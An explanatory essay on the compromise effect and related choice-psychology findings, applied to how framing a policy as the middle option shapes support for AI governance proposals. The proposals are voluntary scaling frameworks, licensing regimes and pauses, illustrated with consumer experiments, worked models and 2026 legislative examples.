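# How framing a policy as the middle option shapes which AI safety policies seem reasonable

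## The middle option and the AI policies it is applied to

The compromise effect is the tendency of an option to gain support when the alternatives change so that it lies between two others. Simonson (1989) named the effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* and tested it on students choosing between products such as televisions and calculators. It may matter for laws too, because people rarely judge a law without another law in mind. For example, a law that requires companies to get a government licence before training or releasing a very capable AI system is the strictest option when the alternatives are "no rules" and "voluntary commitments by the companies". The same law, with its text unchanged, becomes the moderate option when the alternatives are "voluntary commitments" and "an indefinite pause on AI development".

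People who argue about AI policy often describe a proposal by where it sits relative to other proposals. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across the board, and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave them credit for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That phrase places his preferred policy somewhere short of a ban without specifying what the policy is.

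### Menus, shares and two neighbouring effects

A menu is the set of options that a person sees, or has in mind, when judging one of them. An option can be on the menu without being available. Simonson offered students two calculator batteries, one lasting 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one lasting 14 hours with a 4% chance. The list also included a third battery that students could not choose. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours with no chance of corrosion, the 12-hour battery was in the middle and 66% of students chose it. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% chance, the 12-hour battery was at one end of the range and 40% chose it. So a pause with no chance of becoming law could, in principle, affect how people see a licensing law.

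Most formal models of choice assume regularity, the rule that adding an option to a menu cannot increase the number of people who choose an existing option. Suppose 100 people choose between voluntary commitments and licensing, and 60 choose voluntary commitments while 40 choose licensing. Under regularity, adding an indefinite pause to the menu could reduce the number who choose licensing but could not raise it above 40.

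Suppose the new result is 42 for voluntary commitments, 38 for licensing and 20 for the pause. Licensing has lost two supporters, so regularity holds. But its relative share, meaning its share among those who chose either it or voluntary commitments, has risen from 40% to 47.5% (38 out of 80). That counts as a compromise effect. It is surprising because a new option usually takes most of its support from the option it most resembles, and a pause resembles licensing more than it resembles voluntary commitments, so one would expect licensing's relative share to fall. If licensing had instead risen to 45, the result would also have broken regularity, which is a much stronger finding. A campaigner who adds a pause to the debate could improve licensing's standing against voluntary commitments but reduce its overall support.

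The attraction effect looks similar but has a different cause. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options increases that existing option's share. Simonson's students chose between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75, and 31% took the cheaper one. When he added a $2.20 beer also rated 65, a worse deal than the $1.90 beer, the cheapest beer's share rose to 43%. When he instead added a $3.10 beer rated 75, a worse deal than the $2.80 beer, the cheapest beer's share fell to 19%. The rise from 31% to 43% breaks regularity. The counterpart in AI policy would be adding a second licensing law with the same protections and twice the paperwork. A pause, by contrast, offers more caution with greater drawbacks, and some people want it for its own sake, so experiments on the attraction effect are poor evidence about how a pause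 affects support for the options beside it.

Wording frames are different again, because they change how an option is described and leave the menu the same. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and the patient may react differently although the facts are the same. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported the Sanders–Casar bill for the Associated Press as a ban and a temporary pause. Seven weeks later Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the same bill as a permit system. A reader who dislikes pauses and likes permits might well view the bill more favorably after reading the second article.

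### What the three policies would require

A **voluntary scaling framework** is a developer's own published rules tying further AI development or release to safety tests and safeguards. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, helped to develop the idea. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, METR asks a developer to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needs, how it will test for warning signs, whether it would pause if protections fell behind, and how others can check all this. A finding about what a model can do therefore triggers action. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a model that could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive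 cost. The company enforces the policy itself. Its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and its board approves changes to the rules. Anthropic promises a public risk report every three to six months and a roughly annual outside check that it followed its own procedures. It also promises to delay development where it has a clear lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It does not promise to follow unilaterally the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready, though Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy.

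**Licensing regimes.** A licensing regime requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain AI systems. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three stages at which a government could require a licence: assembling the computing hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The conditions could include protecting the model against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities during and after training, and monitoring the model once the public is using it. A government body would enforce them, perhaps the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, whether or not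 it has shown dangerous capabilities. FLOP is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before starting. A 2025 bill in the US Congress would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

A **pause** is a halt to the development of more capable AI, either at once or when stated conditions are met. Proposals differ in what stops, who stops it and what would end the halt. A 2023 open letter, quoted in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. A later statement, whose backers included the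 AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models, Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Violating the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti reported. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and colleagues have proposed that the U.S. Congress halt the building of new data centres until AI safeguards become law. In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily adopted a much narrower pause, on the general release of new advanced models, so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

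These categories overlap. A scaling framework of the kind METR describes includes a conditional pause. The Sanders–Casar pause would be followed by something very close to licensing, since developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Even the label "voluntary" is disputed. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of one group of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back another model, which ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls a "de facto" licensing scheme. In August the administration introduced a framework it called voluntary, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only. Another closely related option is "pacing", the 2026 term for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier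 development without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing down but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and published that essay on the day the company's pause on releases became news.

### Middle on which dimension?

Calling licensing the middle option assumes that the policies can be ordered along a single line. Simonson's experiments on the compromise effect used products designed to have such an order. Each product had two attributes, and a calculator with more functions was also more likely to need repair, so the middle calculator was in the middle on both. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) makes the more general point that whether an option counts as extreme depends on the reference point used to judge it. AI policies differ on many more than two attributes, and their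 order depends on which attribute a person considers.

The usual order by strictness, meaning how much development a policy would prevent, is voluntary framework, licensing, pause, which puts licensing in the middle. A voluntary framework is in the middle if the options on either side are instead "no rules" and licensing. If those same options are ranked by enforceability, a voluntary framework is close to "no rules", because nobody outside the company can compel the company to stop. But some of what began as company policy now has legal force, because California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

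Licensing can be the extreme option too, if policies are ranked by how much a government has to build. Smith wants the licensing body to have in-house experts in machine learning and security, its own computing resources and the ability to react very fast, and warned in January 2024 that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy. A short domestic pause above a fixed computing threshold would plausibly need only a way to find out who has exceeded the threshold and a penalty for doing so. A pause that also had to bind Chinese developers would need far more, which would change the order again. Licensing also carries legal risk. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how developers might challenge it in US courts under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. They would have nothing to challenge in a purely voluntary policy. If policies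 are ranked by how much revenue a developer gives up, a long pause is the extreme option again.

The reference point can also come from outside AI. Casar complained that relying on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. Compared with the rules for new drugs or aircraft, official approval before release seems ordinary and self-regulation seems unusual.

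### Looking moderate, winning support and being good

Whether a policy looks moderate, whether people support it and whether it is good are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

A researcher could test whether licensing looks moderate by asking people to rate it from lax to strict, including a pause in the list of policies for only half of them. A difference between the halves would show a change in how people perceive licensing, but it would not settle how many want it. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may reject licensing because it is moderate, while someone else may want it despite thinking it drastic. Support should therefore be measured separately, such as by a choice, a vote or a rating of how much people favour the policy. Simonson's students made choices and rated how attractive each product was, so the shares above are evidence about support,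 though very little was at stake.

Political outcomes are even harder to interpret. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state AI bills up to June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory bills failed to gain traction while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The stricter bills may have made the modest ones look reasonable, but the result fits equally well with companies putting up less resistance to rules they already followed, or with legislators who would have passed the modest bills anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what happens to a modest bill when there is no stricter one.

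Whether a licensing law is good depends on which dangerous models it stops, which useful ones it delays, and what it costs. The other proposals under consideration may determine whether it passes, but they don't change what it does once in force. Smith worries that loopholes or an incompetent agency would leave serious gaps in a licensing regime, and that an overbroad regime could entrench a few powerful companies. Either fault would remain whether the rejected alternative was a pause or no rules at all.

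## Theories of why a middle option gains support

Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations for why adding a pause to the policy options could make people more likely to prefer licensing to voluntary commitments. These explanations lead to different predictions about who changes their mind. The simplest theory of political choice, by contrast, predicts that licensing should do worse when a pause is added.

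### Voting for the nearest policy

Political scientists often treat policies as points on a line and assume that people back the point nearest their own ideal, a model called spatial voting. For example, three policies, light, middle and strict, might provide 2, 5 and 8 points of safety out of 10, with the public's ideal points spread evenly from 0 to 10. If only light and middle are available, everyone with an ideal above 3.5 backs middle, which wins by 65% to 35%. If strict is added, everyone above 6.5 switches from middle to strict, and nobody who preferred light has a reason to move. Light and strict then get 35% each and middle gets 30%, so middle's share of the combined support for light and middle falls from 65% to 46%.

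Simonson and Tversky derive a similar prediction for shoppers in *Choice in Context* (1992), which reports 22 experiments. If each person has a fixed value for every option and picks the best one, then under plausible conditions a new extreme option should hurt the middle option proportionally more than the opposite extreme. Under another common rule in choice modelling, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a new option leaves the ratio between the old ones unchanged. The compromise effect contradicts both predictions. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, tested the independence rule on thousands of real travel choices around San Francisco and firmly rejected it. Their result shows that the set of available options affects choices outside the laboratory, but not that the middle option benefits.

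Spatial voting gives middle policies an advantage in head-to-head votes. The middle policy beats both the light and the strict one by 65% to 35%, an instance of the median-voter result. So a legislature may pass a moderate bill simply because it is close to what most members want, whether or not anyone has proposed a stricter one.

### Losses that weigh more than gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People usually measure losses from their current situation. In *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), Tversky and Simonson proposed a formal model in which people also treat an option's disadvantages relative to the alternatives as losses. An option at one extreme has a large advantage and a large disadvantage compared with the option at the other extreme, while the middle option has only small advantages and disadvantages compared with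 either. If disadvantages weigh more than advantages, the middle option seems better, an effect called extremeness aversion.

A simple version of the idea scores an option x by comparing it with each rival y and adding up the results:

V(x) = Σ [A(x, y) − λ · D(x, y)]

Here A is the total amount by which x beats y on the attributes where x is better, and D is the total amount by which x falls short of y on the others. The weight on losses is λ (lambda), which is above 1 for loss-averse people.

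The three policies can also be scored for freedom to build, which makes light (2, 8), middle (5, 5) and strict (8, 2). With λ at 2, light gains 3 points of freedom over middle and loses 3 of safety, for a score of 3 − (2 × 3) = −3. Middle also scores −3 against light, so the two tie. When strict is added, light gains 6 points and loses 6 against it, which scores −6 and brings light's total to −9. Strict also totals −9, for the same reason. Middle scores only −3 against strict, for a total of −6, so it now leads by 3 points. With λ at 1, gains and losses cancel and all three policies score zero.

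The same rule can favour a different policy if the set of options shifts along the scale. Suppose "no rules" scores (0, 10) and an indefinite pause scores (10, 0).

| Menu | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|
| No rules, light, middle | −7, −5, −8 |
| Light, middle, strict | −9, −6, −9 |
| Middle, strict, pause | −8, −5, −7 |

The policy called "middle" is the worst option in the first row, the best in the second and the worst in the third, though its scores are the same in all three. A campaigner for the strict policy would want the menu in the third row.

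People may be more loss-averse about some things than others. Simonson and Tversky often found that shoppers avoided the lowest quality on the menu but did not avoid the highest price, a pattern they call polarization. Suppose people give double weight to losses of safety but not to other losses. Adding strict now raises middle's lead over light from 3 points to 6, but strict beats middle by 3 whether or not light is present. Adding middle to a menu of light and strict also widens strict's lead over light, from 6 to 9. Simonson and Tversky have no definite explanation for polarization, but they speculate that shoppers see quality as the goal of a purchase and price as only the means. If voters see safety as the goal of an AI law, a moderate bill could help a stricter one against a weak one, and if they see innovation as the goal, it could do the reverse.

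Researchers have turned extremeness aversion into mathematics in several ways. In 2004 Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan compared four models, which differ mainly in what each option is measured against:

- The relative advantage model, which comes from Tversky and Simonson, compares each option with every rival in turn, like a tournament. It uses the ratio A / (A + D), where D already includes the extra weight on losses. Merely doubling losses would give a ratio of one third for a gap of any size in the example above, so this model needs large disadvantages to count more than proportionally.
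- The loss-aversion model measures gains and losses from one reference point, at the centre of the menu's range on each attribute.
- The contextual concavity model measures each attribute upwards from its lowest level on the menu, with diminishing returns. Moving from worst to middling is then worth more than moving from middling to best.
- The normalized version of that model also adjusts for how wide the range is on each attribute.

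Diminishing returns can produce the same effect as loss aversion. Using square roots, light and middle tie at 1.73 (√0 + √3 for each) when they are the only two options. When strict is added, middle scores √3 + √3 = 3.46, while light and strict each score √6 = 2.45. Kivetz and colleagues found that the two ideas were equivalent both in theory and in their data. Models that took account of the menu predicted choices better than a model with fixed values, and models with a single reference point predicted them better than tournament models.

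That last result could matter in a debate with many proposals. If light, middle, strict and the pause are all on the menu, the formula above, which is a kind of tournament, gives middle and strict the same score, −11, because two of the four policies sit at the strict end. Measured from a single reference point at the centre of the range, (6, 4), middle scores −1 and strict −2, so middle stays ahead. If people judge laws as they judge products, moving the ends of the range should matter more than adding proposals near one end.

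Simonson and Tversky expect all these effects to be weaker among people with well-established preferences. A new bill should barely change how someone who has campaigned for a pause for years sees the existing options, but it might have a large effect on someone who has only just heard of licensing. The way people express a preference may also matter. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* argues that context influences the price people will pay for something less than it influences their choices. A survey that asks people to rate one policy at a time could therefore find a smaller effect than one that asks them to choose from a list.

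### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Simonson (1989) argued instead that people who don't know what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes people looking for reasons to justify a choice to themselves and to others. Someone who can't decide whether safety or freedom matters more can defend the middle policy as providing some of each.

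The middle policy is also a safe choice when the critics' preferences are unknown. If a critic's ideal could lie anywhere between light and strict, the middle policy is at most 3 points of safety away from it, while the light or strict policy could be 6 points away. Simonson saw a weakness in this argument, because a middle option isn't the best at anything and so can be harder to justify.

On this account, legislators whose votes are public should favour middle options more than citizens who vote in secret. Simonson tested the idea by telling some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, and promising the others confidentiality. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger in the first group. In the main study, with 372 students, the difference averaged 2.6 percentage points and was not statistically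 significant.

The threat of having to justify a choice may have been too mild to strengthen the compromise effect, although it strengthened the attraction effect by about 17 points. On a scale from 0 to 10, students who faced it rated their expectation of having to justify their choice at only 4.2 on average, against 2.2 for the other group. Fear of other people's judgement probably adds little to the compromise effect, at least among students choosing mouthwash and calculators. Justifying a choice to oneself could still be important, but it is much harder to vary in an experiment.

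Chernev (2004) offers a rival explanation for some of these results in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*. He argues that an option with equal scores on two matching scales, such as (60, 60), looks like the compromise whatever its position among the options. He had 360 students choose among phones, wines and sunscreens. The balanced option got 57% to 60% of choices whether it was in the middle or at an end. When it was at an end, the middle option got only 21%, compared with 44% when no option was balanced.

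The worked example has this problem, because the middle policy scores (5, 5). Another model of choice shows how balance and position can get mixed up. In *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), an option earns x / (x + y) on each attribute against each rival, where x is its own score and y is the rival's. Under that formula, middle beats light by 1.10 to 0.90 when they are the only two options, and adding strict increases its lead from 0.20 to about 0.30. So middle has some of its advantage before it is the middle option. The third row of the table could help separate the two explanations, since loss aversion favours strict there and balance favours (5, 5). Real laws don't have matching scores out of ten, so balance is probably a bigger problem for experiments than for political debates.

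### Where a policy seems to lie

The range effect starts from perception. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965 that people judge where something falls on a scale partly by its distance from the highest and lowest examples they have in mind:

apparent position = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

When the menu contains only the light and middle policies, the middle policy is the strictest option, at 100% of the range. Adding the strict policy moves it to 50%, and adding the pause as well moves it to 37.5%. Parducci's full theory also gives some weight to a policy's rank among the options. Adding three more bills between the strict policy and the pause would not change the ends of the range, but it would make the middle policy seem even laxer because more of the options would be stricter than it.

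The range effect changes where a policy seems to lie among the options, and extremeness aversion affects how much people like it in that position. Either can happen without the other, so a policy can look moderate without winning support.

The two mechanisms also have different political consequences. Suppose voters back the policy nearest their ideal, and adding strict makes middle seem to provide 4 points of safety instead of 5, but only middle is misperceived. A voter whose ideal is 3.2 used to prefer light and now finds middle closer. A voter whose ideal is 6.2 now finds strict closer, but would have chosen middle if it had still seemed to provide 5 points. A range effect can therefore win over people who thought licensing went too far and put off people who worried that it was too weak. Extremeness aversion should help the middle policy with both groups.

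Simonson and Tversky reject the range effect as an explanation for several of their own results. They cite experiments by Huber and Puto in which changing the rate at which shoppers had to trade one attribute for another affected their choices, while widening the range had no significant effect. That evidence concerns the attraction effect and related contrasts more than the compromise effect, for which Simonson's 1989 study is more relevant. His questionnaire printed the range for the whole market beside each attribute, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators. Students could see that a calculator with 24 functions was near the bottom of the market whatever the other options were, and it still gained support when it was the middle option.

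I would not expect printed ranges to settle the matter for laws, because strictness has no natural unit.

"Strict" mostly means stricter than something else, unlike a count of functions, which means the same thing whatever the other options are. Even stated numbers may not completely protect people from being swayed by those options. Stewart, Chater and colleagues found that the sure sum people judged equal in value to a gamble depended strongly on which options were available, and they list Parducci's theory among the possible explanations.

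### Learning from the menu

An added option may give people information that helps them choose between the other two, though the theories so far treat it as irrelevant to that choice. Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, described a fully rational decision rule that produces the effect. As *Extending Compromise Effect Models* explains it, shoppers are unsure how much quality they need but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They assume the products on sale reflect what other people want, so a shopper who knows her needs are about average can sensibly buy the middle product.

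Citizens could reason in the same way. Few people know how much testing a frontier AI model needs, but many could say whether they are more or less cautious than their neighbours. If the options run from voluntary commitments to a pause because informed people hold views across that range, someone of average caution has a decent reason to pick licensing. Learning that informed people want a pause also gives her evidence that the danger may be greater than she thought. That could raise her support for a pause as well as for licensing, whereas loss aversion gives no reason to expect more support for a pause.

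In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much of the effect comes from such reasoning. They asked people where they thought the available products lay on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and good, and used the answers to calculate how far inference alone should shift choices. Inference accounted for about two-thirds of the average effect for the products they tested, so other causes may also contribute.

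Simonson and Tversky have evidence that inference from the menu is not the full explanation. They offered students gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. Of the students who had first seen gifts that traded $5 for each coupon, 73% later chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had first seen a rate of $15. The students already knew what cash was worth, so it is hard to see what they could have inferred from the earlier gifts. This was a contrast effect rather than a compromise effect, but their camera study found a compromise effect even among people who had already looked over the full range of cameras. The compromise effect is best thought of as partly rational.

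How much of the effect is rational depends on why the options are on the menu. In an invented example, a citizen thinks the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. She believes sincere experts would propose a pause 60% of the time if the danger were high and 20% of the time if it were low, so seeing a pause on the menu should raise her estimate that the danger is high from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that when no expert proposes a pause, a campaigner for licensing proposes one half the time to make licensing look moderate. A pause then appears 80% of the time if the danger is high and 60% if it is low, so her estimate should rise only to 57%. If the campaigner always proposes a pause when no expert does, a pause appears whether the danger is high or low, and her estimate should stay at 50%. If she doesn't know about the campaigner, she will raise her estimate to 75% in either case,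 and the campaigner will have misled her.

*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) showed that buyers can be right to learn from a product line even when firms know they are doing so. A firm may respond by adding a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality meant to increase demand for its other products. A strategic menu can still be informative, unless the person who built it would have added the same option whatever the facts were. The expense of making and stocking an extra product limits how often a firm can profit from bluffing, but a campaigner needs only a press release to announce an extreme proposal.

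A researcher could test whether people treat a menu of policies as evidence by telling some participants that a computer picked the options at random. Any support that came from this inference should then disappear, while support that came from loss aversion should remain. Outside an experiment, citizens have to guess why each option was proposed. If Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio call for prohibition, that is some evidence of how worried experts are. The same text would not be such evidence if a licensing campaigner had drafted it to make licensing look moderate.

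## Consumer experiments on adding an extreme option

In a simple demonstration of the compromise effect, Simonson and Tversky showed students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. One group chose between two cameras, and another chose among the same two and a much more expensive third.

| Menu | $170 camera | $240 camera | $470 camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras (106 students) | 50% | 50% | – |
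| Three cameras (115 students) | 22% | 57% | 21% |

Among students who chose one of the two original cameras, the $240 model's share rose from 50% to 57 / (57 + 22), or about 72%. If the $470 camera had drawn equally from both, each would have ended up with 39.5%. The $170 camera lost 28 points and the $240 camera gained 7, although the $240 camera was the closer substitute for the $470 one and might have been expected to lose more. The rise in relative share was more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

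### Moving an option into the middle

Simonson's 1989 study used a wider range of products. He asked 372 marketing students to choose televisions, apartments, calculators, mouthwashes and calculator batteries, and described each option with two numbers. On average, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle than when it was not. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the 11 options, though one of the nine met only a looser standard than usual.

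That average probably overstates the effect of adding an option to an existing pair, because most of the comparisons are between the middle of one trio and the end of another. The battery experiment allows a fairer test because Simonson also offered 126 students just the two available batteries. Of those students, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. Its share was 66% when an unavailable battery put it in the middle and 40% when a different one put it at an end. So 9 points of that 26-point difference came from moving into the middle, and the other 17 came from moving to an end. For the 14-hour battery, 17 points came from moving into the middle and 9 from moving to an end. Adding a pause to a debate between voluntary commitments and licensing resembles the change from a pair to a trio, which raised the middle battery's share by about 13 points on average.

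An option's position can still determine which option is most popular. Simonson and Tversky offered three groups of 70 to 77 students a choice of portable grills, in which grills with a larger cooking area were heavier.

| Cooking area (square inches) | Menu 1 | Menu 2 | Menu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 31% | – | – |
| 220 | 40% | 27% | – |
| 280 | 29% | 44% | 26% |
| 340 | – | 29% | 47% |
| 400 | – | – | 26% |

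The middle grill was the most popular every time, although it was a different grill each time. The results for calculators were less consistent, because an option at the end of a menu can do well if a rival is bad enough. A calculator with 24 functions got 45% of choices when it was in the middle and 36% when it was the simplest. But it got 47% when it was the most complex, on a menu where one of its rivals had only eight functions and attracted 5% of the students.

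Simonson asked 23 graduate students to talk aloud as they chose. Of the transcripts that ended in a middle choice, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of the others. This suggests that choosing the middle option took more thought, and is evidence against the idea that people pick it to avoid thinking. Most of the students who chose the middle option gave its position as their reason, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative". In a separate survey of 100 students, 65 said they would be more likely to criticise someone who tended not to choose middle options, though some described people who usually choose the middle as "wishy washy".

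The effect of an unavailable option may depend on why it is unavailable. In Simonson's apartment test, half the students chose the apartment that was closer but in worse condition. Its share rose to 66% when the list included an even closer and shabbier apartment that nobody could rent. But when Simonson and Tversky tested the attraction effect with unavailable options, the results were inconsistent. They suspected that the effect depends on whether people think the option is unavailable because it is popular or unpopular. A pause that fails because few people want it might therefore affect support for licensing differently from a popular pause that Congress blocks.

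### Gaining support outright

The $240 camera's rise from 50% to 57% of all choices could easily be chance, because 7 points is only about one standard error with groups of this size. If the rise is real, it breaches regularity, since adding an option increased the share of an existing one. A researcher would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference that small. In Simonson and Tversky's tests with petrol and personal computers, a well-priced middle option gained relative share in all four comparisons, while a poorly priced one lost relative share in all four. None of these tests showed a significant breach of regularity.

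*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons from 13 such studies. On average, the option that became the middle one gained both relative share and share of all choices. Gains in share of all choices were more likely when researchers compared two trios than when they added an option to a pair. Comparing two trios does not test regularity, because neither menu is the other one with something added. *Where are the context effects?*, a separate analysis of the compromise effect and two related effects, covers 23 papers and 29,538 observations. It reports a robust compromise effect on relative share but only a weak one on share of all choices. If policies behave like products, adding a pause could well improve licensing's standing against voluntary commitments, but it may not increase the total number of people who choose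 licensing.

The largest analysis of extremeness aversion specifically is by Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016), in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*. Across 142 experimental observations, people chose middle options significantly more often than other options. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the design of the experiment:

- It tended to be weaker when people traded price against quality, when the products were not durable, and when researchers compared a pair with a trio.
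- It tended to be stronger when options differed on more attributes, when those attributes were not numbers, when the products were practical rather than indulgent, and when the new option was at the high-quality end.

These findings do not clearly support or rule out a large effect for AI policy. Adding a pause expands the menu from two options to three, which should weaken the effect. But AI laws differ on many attributes, few of them numerical, and a pause is at the high-safety end of the menu, all of which should strengthen it.

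Neumann and colleagues also found that different ways of measuring the effect can lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens it. This matters for research on age. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes an experiment in which nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 chose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars from menus of three. Young adults picked the middle option 41% of the time and older people nearly 61% of the time. Extremeness aversion could increase with age, or older people could just have liked the particular tickets, ice cream and binoculars in the middle more. Researchers could tell which only by comparing these choices with choices from a different menu. Neumann and colleagues' 2011 analysis found no significant difference between undergraduates and other groups.

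### Avoiding only one end

Polarization is the tendency to avoid the option with the lowest quality but not the one with the highest price. Simonson and Tversky's study of cassette players, which had 51 to 58 students in each group, is a good example.

| Menu | Emerson, $40 | Mid-range Sony, $65 | Top Sony, $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and mid-range Sony | 45% | 55% | – |
| Mid-range Sony and top Sony | – | 40% | 60% |
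| Emerson and top Sony | 51% | – | 49% |
| All three | 9% | 48% | 43% |

When people chose between only the Emerson and the top Sony, the two were about equally popular. When the mid-range Sony was also available, the top Sony was almost five times as popular as the Emerson. Adding the top Sony to a choice between the Emerson and the mid-range Sony raised the mid-range model's share among people who chose one of those two from 55% to 84%. But its share of all choices fell from 55% to 48%, because the top Sony took share from both models, mostly from the Emerson.

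Brand could be part of the reason, because the cheap player was the only one not made by Sony. It can't be the whole explanation, because binoculars and dental insurance produced a similar pattern without brand names. When students chose between $20 binoculars with 7-times magnification and $44 binoculars with 17-times magnification, 55% took the more powerful pair. Simonson and Tversky then added a pair with 12-times magnification, at a different price for each group. At $28, 53% chose the new pair, and the share choosing the most powerful pair fell to 35%. At $36, the new pair was a poor deal and only 24% chose it, but the share choosing the most powerful pair rose to 71%, and the share choosing the weakest fell from 45% to 5%.

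That rise from 55% to 71% violates regularity, but the option that gained was at the end of the menu. Simonson and Tversky counted violations in five of their seven polarization tests with dental insurance, binoculars and computers. Some increases were very small, such as the one from 43% to 45% for the most generous dental plan.

These results should worry a campaigner for licensing if people treat safety in an AI law as they treat quality in a product. Adding a pause to the options could weaken voluntary commitments and still leave licensing with fewer supporters than before, because many people would choose the pause. A moderate bill could also help a much stricter one if it imposed almost the same costs for far less protection, as the $36 binoculars did. The comparison would fail if voters disliked strict laws more than shoppers dislike high prices.

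### Balance without a middle position

Chernev argued in 2004 that an option with equal scores on two matching scales can look like a compromise even at the end of the menu. Chernev repeated the test in *Context Effects without a Context* (2005), with 429 students choosing MP3 players and electronic organisers. An option that scored 70 on both attributes got 53% of choices at one end of the menu and 63% at the other. The middle option got 31% and 26% on those menus, compared with 47% and 48% on menus with no balanced option.

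The balanced option got a 52% share when it was in the middle, only slightly more than an unbalanced option got there. So the effects of balance and a middle position do not simply add together. Chernev also told some of the students that they would have to justify their choices, which had no significant overall effect on the middle option's share.

The same thing could happen with policies if a think tank scored every AI bill out of 10 for safety and for innovation. A bill with two sixes might look like the sensible compromise whether or not there was a stricter bill beside it. An experiment that uses such scorecards to test the compromise effect on policies should therefore include menus on which the balanced bill is not in the middle. The scores would also depend on how the think tank built the scales, and a different way of counting innovation could give the same bill a 6 and a 3.

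### Longer menus

Most of these experiments offered two or three options, but public debates usually involve more. In *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, Stanley and Wedell (2024) gave people a grocery-shopping task and found that the compromise and attraction effects were both significantly weaker with nine alternatives than with three. Eye tracking showed that people looked at a smaller share of the information when there were more options. They were also more likely to decide by the attribute they considered most important, which tends to favor the option that is best on that attribute over a compromise.

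Sharif's *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger menus, across nine studies with 9,671 participants. A small menu might have one very expensive product, while a large one has several, so each of them seems less extreme. The effect held for purchases and for activities, whether the choices were hypothetical or had real consequences. Some mixes of options in the larger menu weakened the effect.

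This suggests that the number of strict proposals could determine which policies benefit from them. A single call for a pause might make licensing look moderate. By late 2026, however, the debate included a proposed ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on other advanced AI and a moratorium on new data centres. If policies work like the products in Sharif's studies, each of these proposals makes the others look less unusual, and a pause could draw some of the support that licensing might have gained.

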